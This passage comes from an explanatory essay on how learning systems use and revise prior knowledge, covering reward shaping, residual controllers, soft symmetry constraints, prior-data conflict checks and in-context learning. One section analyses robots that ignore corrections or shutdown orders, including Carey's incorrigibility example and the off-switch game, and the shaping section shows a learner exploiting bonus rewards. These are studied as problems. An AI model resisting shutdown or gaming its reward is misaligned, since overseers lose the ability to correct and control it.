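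The symmetry didn't make the network accurate. In three dimensions its error was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes, and the ordinary network did at least as well on the orientations it had trained on. Wang's proof also requires the world to have the symmetry. A level table has no preferred compass direction, but tilting the table breaks the symmetry because the block then slides downhill.

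Safety limits should be hard for a different reason. A speed limit on a robot arm is a decision about which risks to take, so data can't refute it the way it could refute a belief about the world. A learner that could overrule the limit would have to exceed it to find out what happens. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a proposal for improving robots that learned by imitation, places the learned part of the controller under a fixed layer of constraints. If that layer reduces a command to a permitted size, the training log must still record the action the policy chose. Engineers can also use the log to see how often the limit applied and whether they set it too low.

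Most engineering knowledge is roughly right in most situations, but it is not exact and safety does not depend on it. Researchers have found several ways to use such knowledge while still letting data overrule it.

### Weighting old knowledge by how well it predicts

Mitchell and Thrun (1992), in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. (Mitchell also made the 1980 argument about bias.) The robot had five actions, each with its own *action model*, a neural network that had already learned to predict the next state from the current one. The robot still had to learn Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Once it knew Q, it could pick the action with the highest value.

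Ordinary reinforcement learning fits Q to the rewards that the robot received. Explanation-based neural network learning gets more out of each episode, in three steps:

1. Explain. The program goes back over the finished episode and uses the action models to predict each state, and the final reward, from what came before.
2. Analyse. The action models are smooth functions, so the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the final reward with respect to each earlier state. A slope might show, for example, how much reward the robot would have lost by starting slightly nearer the obstacle.
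3. Learn. The program adjusts Q to fit both the observed rewards and the estimated slopes.

The slopes help because a great many curves pass through the same three points, and far fewer pass through them at the right angles.

But the slopes come from action models that may be wrong. To limit the damage, the program compares every predicted state with the state that actually occurred:

accuracy = 1 − ‖predicted state − observed state‖ / (maximum prediction error)

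For a state n steps before the end of the episode, the program multiplies the accuracies of the next n predictions and uses the product as the weight of the slope, relative to a weight of 1 for the observed reward. If every prediction has an accuracy of 0.9, a slope three steps from the end gets a weight of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the accuracies are 0.5, it gets 0.125. The program does this for every step of every episode, so the same action model can have much more influence on the open floor than near a wall.

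Mitchell and Thrun tried nine sets of action models, trained on 5 to 8,192 examples per action. Robots with better models performed better, and those with the worst models did about as well as a robot that had none. This is a very good result for a prior, since the bad models did almost no harm. However, the evidence is limited to averages over three runs in a simulated world without noise. The accuracy check is also indirect, because it tests the models' predictions but the program learns from their slopes. A model's predictions can be nearly right while its slopes are badly wrong. Mitchell and Thrun called the weighting a heuristic and left open how generally it would work.

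### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A robot rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before reaching it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. These rewards express prior knowledge about what progress looks like, and the robot can easily learn the wrong thing from them.

Suppose a robot stands two steps from a goal worth 1 point, and the designer adds 1 point for every step towards it. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (here 0.9) for each step of delay. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 for the first step and 0.9 × (1 + 1) for the second, a total of 2.8. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ..., or about 5.26, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

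Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards of the wrong form, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), which is a guess at how good that state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Add up these rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting, and nearly everything cancels:

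[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Final states have a potential of zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains when an episode reaches one. The same is true of an episode that never ends, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the robot started, every policy gets the same bonus, and the best policy without the extra rewards is still the best one with them.

Here are the totals for the robot two steps from its goal, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential:

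| Behaviour | Goal reward alone | With 1 point per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.90 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| One step back on the way | 0.73 | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.00 |

The last column is the first column plus 2 in every row. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

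Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with Φ as its estimate of how good each state is. Shaping is therefore a revisable prior, because experience corrects the designer's initial guess.

A bad guess can still do a lot of harm, because the theorem covers which policy is best but not how long a learner will take to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance. Dying in the lava ends the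 episode, so the lava has a potential of zero, like the goal. Halfway across, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.12, and a step into the lava earns 0.5. Over whole episodes the shaping rewards for dying and for arriving are equal, as the theorem requires, so only the task's own reward separates them, and an agent that has never reached the goal doesn't know about that reward yet.

If a time limit cuts the episode short, the final state isn't a true ending and the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. In the lava study, with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, this term could be up to about 4% of the largest potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every potential can speed up learning, even though it doesn't change how the designer ranked the states. The theorem covers only rewards,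 so there is no such guarantee when designers shape what the robot observes or where it starts.

### Corrections to a hand-written controller

A hand-written controller is a prior as well, because it favours certain actions before any learning starts. In *residual policy learning*, the robot adds a learned correction to the controller's output:

action = π(s) + f(s)

Here π is the fixed controller and f is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) initializes the network's last layer to zero, so the robot begins by doing exactly what the controller would do. The controller can be very simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) used one that moves the gripper towards its target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance.

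Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The controller alone succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were in their usual positions, but in only 2 of 20 when they were turned at random by up to 20 degrees. Adding the learned correction raised that to 15 of 20. After about three hours of training, the robot had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which is hard to program by hand. In simulation, the researchers also added a constant error to the motor commands, and the network learned to cancel it.

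Silver and colleagues worked on six simulated tasks. The controller did worst on the one where the robot had to drag a block with a hook using noisy readings of both objects' positions, succeeding about 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning from scratch made no progress on it, but combining the two raised success to about 80%. To find out why, the researchers tested a version in which the controller only suggested actions during exploration and had no part in the final policy. Overall, this version did better than learning from scratch and worse than the full method, but it did very poorly on the noisy hook task. So the controller did more than lead the learner to its first rewards. Silver and colleagues suspect that correcting a mediocre controller is easier than learning the whole task.

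Whether data can overrule the controller depends on how large the correction may be. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, and the controller outputs 0.8 in a situation where the right action is −0.8. An unlimited correction can supply the −1.6 needed. If the correction can't exceed 0.2 in either direction, the action stays at 0.6 or above, however long the robot trains. Some newer methods set such a bound. *Res-HIL* (2026) mentions Policy Decorator, which adds bounded corrections to large policies trained by imitating demonstrations. A bound keeps the robot close to behaviour that already works, but it also makes part of the prior hard, so it belongs in the inventory.

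Even without a bound, the robot may never collect the data that would overrule its controller. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021), by a team in a competition for robot hands, lists as an advantage that the learner hardly has to explore beyond behaviour close to the controller's. That helps if the best behaviour is nearby, but the robot won't discover a better one that lies further away. *Res-HIL* deals with this by having people step in where the original policy fails and show the robot which correction to make. All of these designs let data overrule the prior, but finding out whether the data did so takes a separate check after training.

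### Symmetry as a preference

The idea of a base plus a correction also works inside a neural network. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, built networks in which each layer computes A(x) + B(x). Part A can represent only functions that have the symmetry, while part B can represent anything. Training then adds a penalty to the loss:

‖A‖²/2σₐ² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b²

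In the experiments on physical systems, σₐ² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1, so a weight of a given size was penalized 100,000 times as heavily in the flexible part as in the symmetric part. The network therefore uses the flexible part only where the better fit outweighs the penalty.

Finzi and colleagues compared this soft version with a strictly symmetric network and an unconstrained one. When the symmetry was exact, the soft network did about as well as the strict one. For a pendulum in the wind, where the symmetry is only approximate, the soft network beat both. When the researchers deliberately built in the wrong symmetry, the strict network failed, but the soft network matched the unconstrained one. In image classification, where the symmetric part was a convolution, the soft network misclassified 12.6% of test images, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for an unconstrained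 one.

These are impressive results for a prior that has so little downside when it is right. But the soft symmetry raised the error over 100 steps from 16% to 20% in predicting the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and it made reinforcement learning unstable on a simulated humanoid.

The designer still has to choose the penalties, whereas newer methods let the training data set the amount of flexibility. In *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025) multiply the flexible part of each layer by a number w, which starts at 1. A second number, λ, pushes w towards zero, and the push gets stronger for as long as w stays above zero. If the data have the symmetry, w shrinks to zero. If they don't, w may keep swinging around zero, which is a sign that the symmetry is wrong. A second version of the method then leaves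 some permanent flexibility in the layers where the constraint was hardest to satisfy.

On motion-capture recordings of a running person, this second version cut the prediction error from 35.3 to 23.8. The result for simulated charged particles is more surprising, because there the symmetry is exact. A network that started out flexible and ended up strictly symmetric needed 5,000 training examples to match one that was strictly symmetric from the start and had 9,000. Apparently, even a true constraint can make it harder for the optimiser to reach a good solution, by ruling out some of the paths to it.

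Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, proved a limit on the flexibility that remains after training. The limit depends on how far the data are from being symmetric, and is zero if they are perfectly symmetric. They tested this on naming three-dimensional shapes, such as chairs. The flexible parts faded to zero when the shapes had random orientations, but some flexibility remained when all the shapes were aligned.

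| Network | Accuracy, random orientations | Accuracy, aligned shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly symmetric | 68% | 68% |
| Finzi and colleagues' soft symmetry | 77% | 89% |
| Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues' method | 80% | 90% |

The flexible networks do better in the right-hand column, but whether that is useful depends on what the network is for. They could learn which way up a chair usually is because somebody had aligned the files, and relying on that would hurt a robot that comes across a chair lying on its side. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, object to lasting flexibility in general because it allows a network to exploit the biases of its dataset. Their method breaks the symmetry only during training. It adds a signal about position to the input and fades it out, so the finished network is strictly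 symmetric again. This needs much less computation than adding a flexible part to every layer, but the designer has to be sure of the symmetry because the data cannot overrule it in the finished network.

### What a weaker prior costs

If data can easily overrule a prior, an unlucky run of trials will sometimes overrule it even when it is right. Such a prior also saves fewer trials. If the engineers were right about their grasp, someone who starts from the flat prior instead of Beta(90, 10) has to run about 100 extra grasps to be equally sure.

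The mixture prior keeps most of this benefit as long as the data agree with the belief. How it reacts to disagreement depends on the weight of the flat part. The table gives the estimated success rate after three different results:

| Weight on the flat part | 6 of 10 succeed | 35 of 50 succeed | 5 of 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 83% | 63% |
| 1% | 86% | 81% | 12% |
| 20% | 70% | 71% | 12% |
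| 100% | 58% | 69% | 12% |

If the true rate is 90%, about one set of ten attempts in 80 will have four or more failures, and engineers who put 20% on the flat part will then wrongly drop their estimate to 70%. With a weight of 1%, they would barely change it. But if the true rate is 70%, engineers with the 20% weight get it nearly right after 50 trials, while those with the 1% weight are still at 81%. No weight is best in both cases. Even 1% is enough to correct the gross error in the last column, so the choice of weight matters mainly for moderate errors.

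Statisticians who run clinical trials have the same difficulty when weighting old data. The weights are meant to express a belief about whether the old data apply, but according to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, statisticians often choose them so that the trial won't too often declare a useless drug effective. Old data from a different kind of patient can increase that risk, as *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) explains. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites an argument by Cuffe that a trial with strict limits on this risk may gain no power (the chance of detecting a drug that works) from the old data, and may even lose some.

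In residual policy learning, noise can overrule a good controller early in training. Silver and colleagues saw the robot's success rate drop before it recovered and overtook the alternatives. Their learner evaluates actions with a second network, the *critic*, which starts untrained, so the first corrections are based on poor estimates. They trained the critic alone for a while before allowing any corrections. Lengthening this phase made the drop smaller but had little effect on the total training time. The robot-hand team similarly held the correction at zero for the first million steps. Both groups in effect made the prior hard until the learner had seen enough data to have a chance of improving on it.

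## Checking whether the data did overrule the prior

Even when data can overrule a prior, they may not change it as much as they should. The grasping robot failed 45 of 50 attempts, yet its estimated success rate fell only from 90% to 63%. An engineer who saw only the 63% could not tell that the estimate should have fallen much further.

The easiest check uses only the prior and the data. Refitting with a weaker or stronger prior takes a little more work. Starting again from a deliberately wrong prior takes the most work, because it requires new data or a simulator.

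### How surprising were the data?

Before any trial is run, a prior over success rates implies a probability for every possible result. These probabilities form the *prior predictive distribution*. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) test for conflict by adding up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. If this total, the tail probability, is very small, the prior and the data conflict.

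In Evans and Moshonov's example, the prior is Beta(5, 20), with a mean of 20%, and nine of ten trials succeed. Under this prior, nine successes have a probability of 0.000109 and ten have a probability of 0.0000076. Every other result is more probable, so the tail probability is the sum of these two, 0.000117, or about one in 8,500. The true success rate used to generate the data was 90%, so the warning was correct.

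For the robot's Beta(90, 10) prior, the same calculation gives:

| Result | Estimate after the trials | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 succeed | 90% | 0.84 |
| 6 of 10 succeed | 87% | 0.018 |
| 35 of 50 succeed | 83% | 0.0015 |
| 5 of 50 succeed | 63% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

The estimates in the middle two rows look normal, but the tail probabilities show that something is probably wrong. Getting 35 successes in 50 is a strong reason to run more trials, while 6 in 10 is a weaker one because it could just be bad luck.

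A large tail probability doesn't show that the prior is right. Under a flat prior, every number of successes is equally probable, so the tail probability is always 1. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead measure how far the data moved the probabilities, and compare that distance with the distances for data simulated from the prior. This comparison is needed because data normally move a weak prior a long way, so a big change doesn't by itself indicate a conflict.

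Before running either check, an analyst should ask whether the basic model of the data makes sense. If the gripper wore out during the 50 trials, no single success rate describes them, and a better prior over success rates won't help. Evans and Moshonov point out that more data can overcome a bad prior but can't fix a bad model of the data.

They also think it is hard to justify changing the prior only to remove a conflict, and would rather collect more data. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes Evans and Jang's alternative, in which the analyst prepares a series of increasingly weak priors in advance and moves along it until the conflict disappears. The paper adds that a conflict sometimes needs no response, because the data overwhelm the prior anyway.

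### Does the conclusion depend on the prior?

An analyst can check whether a conflict matters by varying the strength of the prior and seeing whether the conclusion changes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) does this by raising the prior to a power α, which flattens the prior when α is below 1 and sharpens it when α is above 1. Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1), so α = 0.5 turns Beta(90, 10) into Beta(45.5, 5.5), which is equivalent to about half as many trials.

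| Result | α = 0.5 | Original prior | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 succeed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 35 of 50 succeed | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| 5 of 50 succeed | 50% | 63% | 74% |

The analyst then does the same to the *likelihood*, the part of Bayes' rule that contains the data. Doubling its power is equivalent to observing all the data twice. After 5 successes in 50 trials, this lowers the estimate from 63% to 50%, while doubling the power of the prior raises it to 74%. The prior and the data conflict when strengthening them moves the estimate in opposite directions, as it does here.

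If only changes to the likelihood have much effect on the conclusion, the data mostly determine it, which is usually what the analyst wants. If the prior matters and the likelihood hardly does, the data contain little information. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who believes an event happens about once in 1,000 cases and then observes 100 cases without one. These observations don't contradict the prior, but the researcher's conclusion still comes mostly from it.

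None of this requires refitting the model. Bayesian software usually represents the posterior by thousands of random draws, and the method reweights each draw by its prior probability density raised to the power α − 1. It then measures how far the whole posterior moves, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports the rate of change per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat 0.05 or more as a warning, which for a standard normal distribution corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations.

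In one of their cases, a model predicted people's body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same prior on each coefficient. All the estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist size had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood, which indicates a conflict between the two. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a wrist coefficient has to be large to affect the prediction much, and the shared prior was pulling it towards zero. After the researchers rescaled the priors to suit each measurement, the wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivities no longer indicated a conflict.

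This change was fair because nobody had meant the original prior to express anything about wrists. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against tuning priors until the warnings stop, and say that it may be right to keep a prior based on real knowledge.

Power-scaling can't detect the effect of a hard constraint in the prior. Zero raised to any power is zero, and a flat prior stays flat, so changing α doesn't move the 80.4% estimate from the worst prior in the example, which excluded success rates below 80%. The tail probability does reveal the problem, since it is less than 10⁻²⁷, and this is a good reason to run both checks.

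Many learning systems don't compute a posterior, but their designers can still retrain them with a penalty halved or doubled. Jonschkowski did something similar when he tried equal weights on his robotic priors.

### How long does a wrong prior last?

The most direct test is to give the learner a prior known to be wrong and count how many observations it takes to overrule it. The tester has to know the right answer, so this works best in a simulator or with a large set of existing data.

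Suppose a grasp really succeeds 90% of the time, and the tester starts the robot from priors centred much lower. If exactly nine in ten trials succeed, the estimates come within five percentage points of the truth after:

| Starting prior | Estimate before the trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 1,500 |
| 80% Beta(10, 90), 20% flat | 18% | about 14 |
| Flat from 0% to 20%, zero above | 10% | never |
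| Flat from 0% to 100%, for comparison | 50% | about 14 |

The first figure comes from the formula kd/(k + n), which gives the distance from the truth after n trials if the prior counts for k trials and starts at a distance d. Setting 100 × 0.8/(100 + n) equal to 0.05 gives n = 1,500. The last row matters because even a learner with no strong belief needs some trials, and only the trials beyond that number are due to the wrong prior.

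For this kind of problem, Evans and Moshonov give a limit, which can be calculated before collecting data, on how far a Beta(a, b) prior can move the peak of the posterior from where a flat prior would put it. Whatever the data, the distance after n trials is at most (a + b − 2)/(a + b + n − 2). For Beta(90, 10), the limit is 66 percentage points after 50 trials and reaches five points only after 1,862.

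No such formula exists for most neural networks, so their designers have to run the experiment. Finzi and colleagues ran a version of it by building the wrong symmetry into their networks, and Mitchell and Thrun ran another with badly trained action models.

A robot should take this test while choosing its own actions, because a wrong prior can steer it away from the evidence that would correct it. A recorded dataset supplies that evidence whatever the robot would have done, so it can make recovery look much faster than it would be when the robot acts for itself.

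### Corrections that no objective explains

A robot that learns what a person wants may be unable to represent it, which is a worse problem than a badly weighted prior. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The arm scored each path on three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It represented a person's objective as a set of weights on these features, and learned by finding the weights that explained how the person guided it.

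Suppose the person steers the cup away from her body to avoid spilling coffee on herself. No set of weights can express this preference, but ordinary Bayesian learning will still favour whichever weights fit least badly.

Bobu and colleagues detect the problem with a number β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows an objective:

P(path | weights, β) is proportional to exp(−β × cost of the path under those weights)

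All paths are equally probable when β is zero, and as β grows, the probability shifts toward the best path until nearly all of it is there. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it along with the weights.

Suppose there are ten possible paths, and under some set of weights one path has cost 0 and the other nine have cost 1. If the person demonstrates the path with cost 0, its probability is 10% with β = 0 and 69% with β = 3, so the demonstration favours the higher β. If she demonstrates one of the other paths, the probabilities are 10% and 3%, which favours the lower β. The estimate of β therefore falls towards zero when her path has a high cost under every set of weights. At β = 0, her path is equally probable under all the weights, so the robot's prior over them stays unchanged.

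The researchers tested this with 12 people who guided a real arm. When participants were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When they were told to keep it away from the person's body, confidence was correctly low for every set of weights.

But the method failed when the participants started from a different position, although the arm's task was the same. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. No single demonstration could have revealed the mistake, but combining all 12 lowered the robot's confidence, because the other participants had gone close to the laptop.

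Pushing the arm while it moves is a quicker way to correct it, but the full calculation is too slow for that. The robot instead compares the person's push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on human effort. β is high for a push straight down towards the table, which brings the cup closer to it efficiently, and low for a mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup a little. The robot uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that its features explain the push. It then multiplies the usual change in the weights by that probability.

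Another 12 people tried this in a user study that in effect tested a wrong prior, since the robot started each task with incorrect weights. It carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the participants had to correct it. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a standard method with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did about equally well. The participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding them.

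That mixed verdict makes sense, because the method only detects that a feature is missing and prevents the robot from learning something false in its place. It doesn't supply the feature. Bobu and colleagues also warn that detection gets harder as the hypothesis space grows, because a large space will contain some objective that fits almost any single correction. This is a serious limitation for objectives represented by large neural networks. A low β can also mean that the features are fine but the model of human behaviour is wrong.

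### When a robot resists correction

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot can't explain a correction, it could either stop and ask about it or ignore it and carry on. Ignoring the correction is sensible if it was a stray bump, but could be disastrous if the person has seen a danger that the robot has no feature for.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that treats each order as evidence about what a person wants and then acts on its estimate. The paper proves that when people sometimes give bad orders, the best robot of this type does better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct.

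A wrong model can make a robot disobey orders. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and the only feature in its objective is speed. If the weight on speed is positive, 70 is best, and if it is negative, 30 is best. No weight makes 50 better than both, so a passenger who orders 50 will never get it, however often she repeats the order. Milli and colleagues prove in general that such a robot can follow an order only if the ordered action is best under some objective in its hypothesis space.

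In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned to perform as well as possible. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. A robot that picks the weights under which the order is most probable should nearly always obey a first order if it has the right features. If it would often have refused, features are probably missing, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than the same robot without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

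In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants can have a reason to let her switch it off. Carey (2017) argues in response, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that such robots can't be relied on to shut down. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping with them.)

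In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what she wants. She knows which, but the robot has to learn it from her orders. In one game in ten, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so that the −50 becomes +54. The robot then takes the risky action whatever she orders, and it ignores an order to shut down because continuing appears to be worth more.

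A faulty robot and a −50 outcome occur together in 5% of games, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points. She can't gain more than 2 points in any game, so she loses on average however she chooses her orders. More orders wouldn't help, because they only tell the robot what she wants, and the mistake is in how it calculates rewards. Carey notes that an error in the prior could cause the same problem.

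Forcing the robot to shut down when ordered fixes the problem in this game and gives the person an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works, the faulty version will avoid them, and the average becomes negative again.

Any method can fail if someone programs it wrongly, but a shutdown button is there for when other things have already gone wrong, so it should depend on as few of them as possible. Carey would prefer it to depend on one small, verified module instead of an entire prior and reward function. He also objects that Milli and colleagues' test addresses only some kinds of error and leaves the robot unsafe if it has any of the others.

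Later work has pursued both approaches. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. It leaves open how this result depends on the robot's prior. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference to people a separate aim that always outranks the task, so the robot doesn't have to infer from its prior that deference is worthwhile. This seems the better choice for shutdown, for the same reason that a robot arm's speed limit should be a hard constraint. For everyday corrections, adding features and testing for missing ones seem more useful.

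### Examples that contradict pretraining

Language models get their priors from pretraining, and nobody can write those priors down as a distribution and halve their strength. But a user can put contrary evidence in the prompt. Models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

The standard experiment swaps the labels in those examples, making it a wrong-prior test that changes the correct labels instead of the prior. A model classifying film reviews, for instance, might see glowing ones marked "negative" and scathing ones marked "positive". It will label the next review in the ordinary way if it relies on what it learned in pretraining, or follow the swap if the examples overrule that prior.

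*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and swapped a growing share of the labels. The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a falling score meant a model was following the examples. In many model families, large models' scores fell as more labels were swapped, but small models' scores didn't. On the SUBJ dataset, however, models of every size followed the swapped labels, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

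A year later, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 examples in all, 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five runs. Larger models again overrode their pretraining more easily, whether or not they had been trained to follow instructions. But the study also describes this as greater sensitivity to noise. If a quarter of the labels are wrong by mistake, the model should stick to its prior.

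*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) used a stricter test, checking whether LLaMa and Falcon models learn swapped labels as well as ordinary ones. It gave the models as many examples as each task and model allowed, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The models usually did significantly worse with the swapped labels. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, because examples can move a model far from its prior without completely overruling it.

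That is odd if the models are following Bayes' rule. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, ordinary labels and swapped labels, and gives the swap a prior probability of one in a million. Under either possibility, it expects 90% of the examples to carry the label that possibility predicts. Each swapped example multiplies the odds in favour of the swap by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After seven swapped examples the swap has a probability of about 83%, and after 16 it is practically certain. A learner that still does worse with swapped labels after many examples either started with a far stronger prior or isn't updating in this way.

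The two explanations differ in what should happen as examples accumulate. In a Bayesian learner of this kind, each swapped example adds the same amount to the log odds, so a stronger prior delays the switch without changing the slope of the log odds. The order of the examples doesn't matter, so if shuffling them changes the answer, the model isn't applying Bayes' rule to them as independent evidence, even if it ends up with the right label.

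Varying the share of swapped labels gives another test. With enough examples, this learner would keep the labels' ordinary meanings while clearly fewer than half were swapped, and switch to the swapped ones once clearly more than half were. A steady decline in its score across the whole range would look more like copying the mixture of labels in the prompt. The score with every label swapped can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter needs the whole curve. The models in these three studies are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how easily a prompt overrules a current model.

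## Measuring how much of the answer the prior already holds

Even a learner that would abandon its prior as soon as the data contradicted it may have very little to learn. The oatmeal program was one example, since it put half its prior weight on "hot bowls are tasty."

We usually measure how much a prior supplies, and how much it leaves to learn, in *bits*. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking one of the 256 rules takes 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256. A prior that leaves two equally likely rules, one of them correct, supplies 7 of these bits and leaves one for the data to supply. In general, picking out a rule with prior probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits. The table shows how many of the 8 bits each prior supplies if all hot bowls are tasty, and if all of them are tasty except the bright, reeking one.

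| Prior | All hot bowls are tasty | All but the bright, reeking one |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 rules equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| Smell makes no difference (16 rules) | 4 | Rule excluded |
| Only "hot" or "bright" | 7 | Rule excluded |
| Half the weight on "hot" | 7 | −1 |
| 99.9% of the weight on "hot" | 7.999 | −10 |
| Only "hot" | 8 | Rule excluded |

The half-weight prior supplies as much of the answer as the two-rule prior, although it excludes no rules. If the favoured rule is wrong, the learner needs one extra bit of evidence to reject it. Putting 99.9% on one rule supplies nearly the whole answer, but if that rule is wrong, the learner needs ten extra bits. Calculating these figures requires knowing the right answer.

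### Skill that priors or data can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet made this kind of accounting part of a definition of intelligence in the 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because unlimited priors or unlimited experience can produce any level of skill. A programmer could write a perfect strategy for a game into a program, or train the program on so many games that hardly any position is new. Either program would win, but its wins wouldn't show how it handles situations nobody prepared it for. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which compares the skill a system reaches with the priors and experience it needed.

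The formal version measures information by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task to the required level of skill. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | X) is the length when X is available for free. Then

priors = [H(S) − H(S | the system's initial state)] / H(S)

This is the share of the solution's description that the system already had before training. The *generalisation difficulty* of the task is

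H(S | T) / H(S)

where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. The difficulty is near 0 if T also solves the rest of the task, and near 1 if T is no help with it. A third term, experience, adds up the share of the solution that the training data supplied, counting at each step only what the system didn't already have. For each task, the score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

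and Chollet averages it over tasks and over the possible training sequences.

Suppose systems A, B and C reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 for each. A has priors of 0.7 and experience of 0.1, B has 0.1 and 0.7, and C has 0.1 and 0.3. For one unit of skill, A and B both score 0.5/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.63, although most of A's help came from its designer and most of B's came from data. C scores 1.25 because it needed half as much help in total. In the full formula, generalisation difficulty also depends on the system's initial state, so a system that starts with the whole solution has a difficulty of about zero and scores about zero however well it performs.

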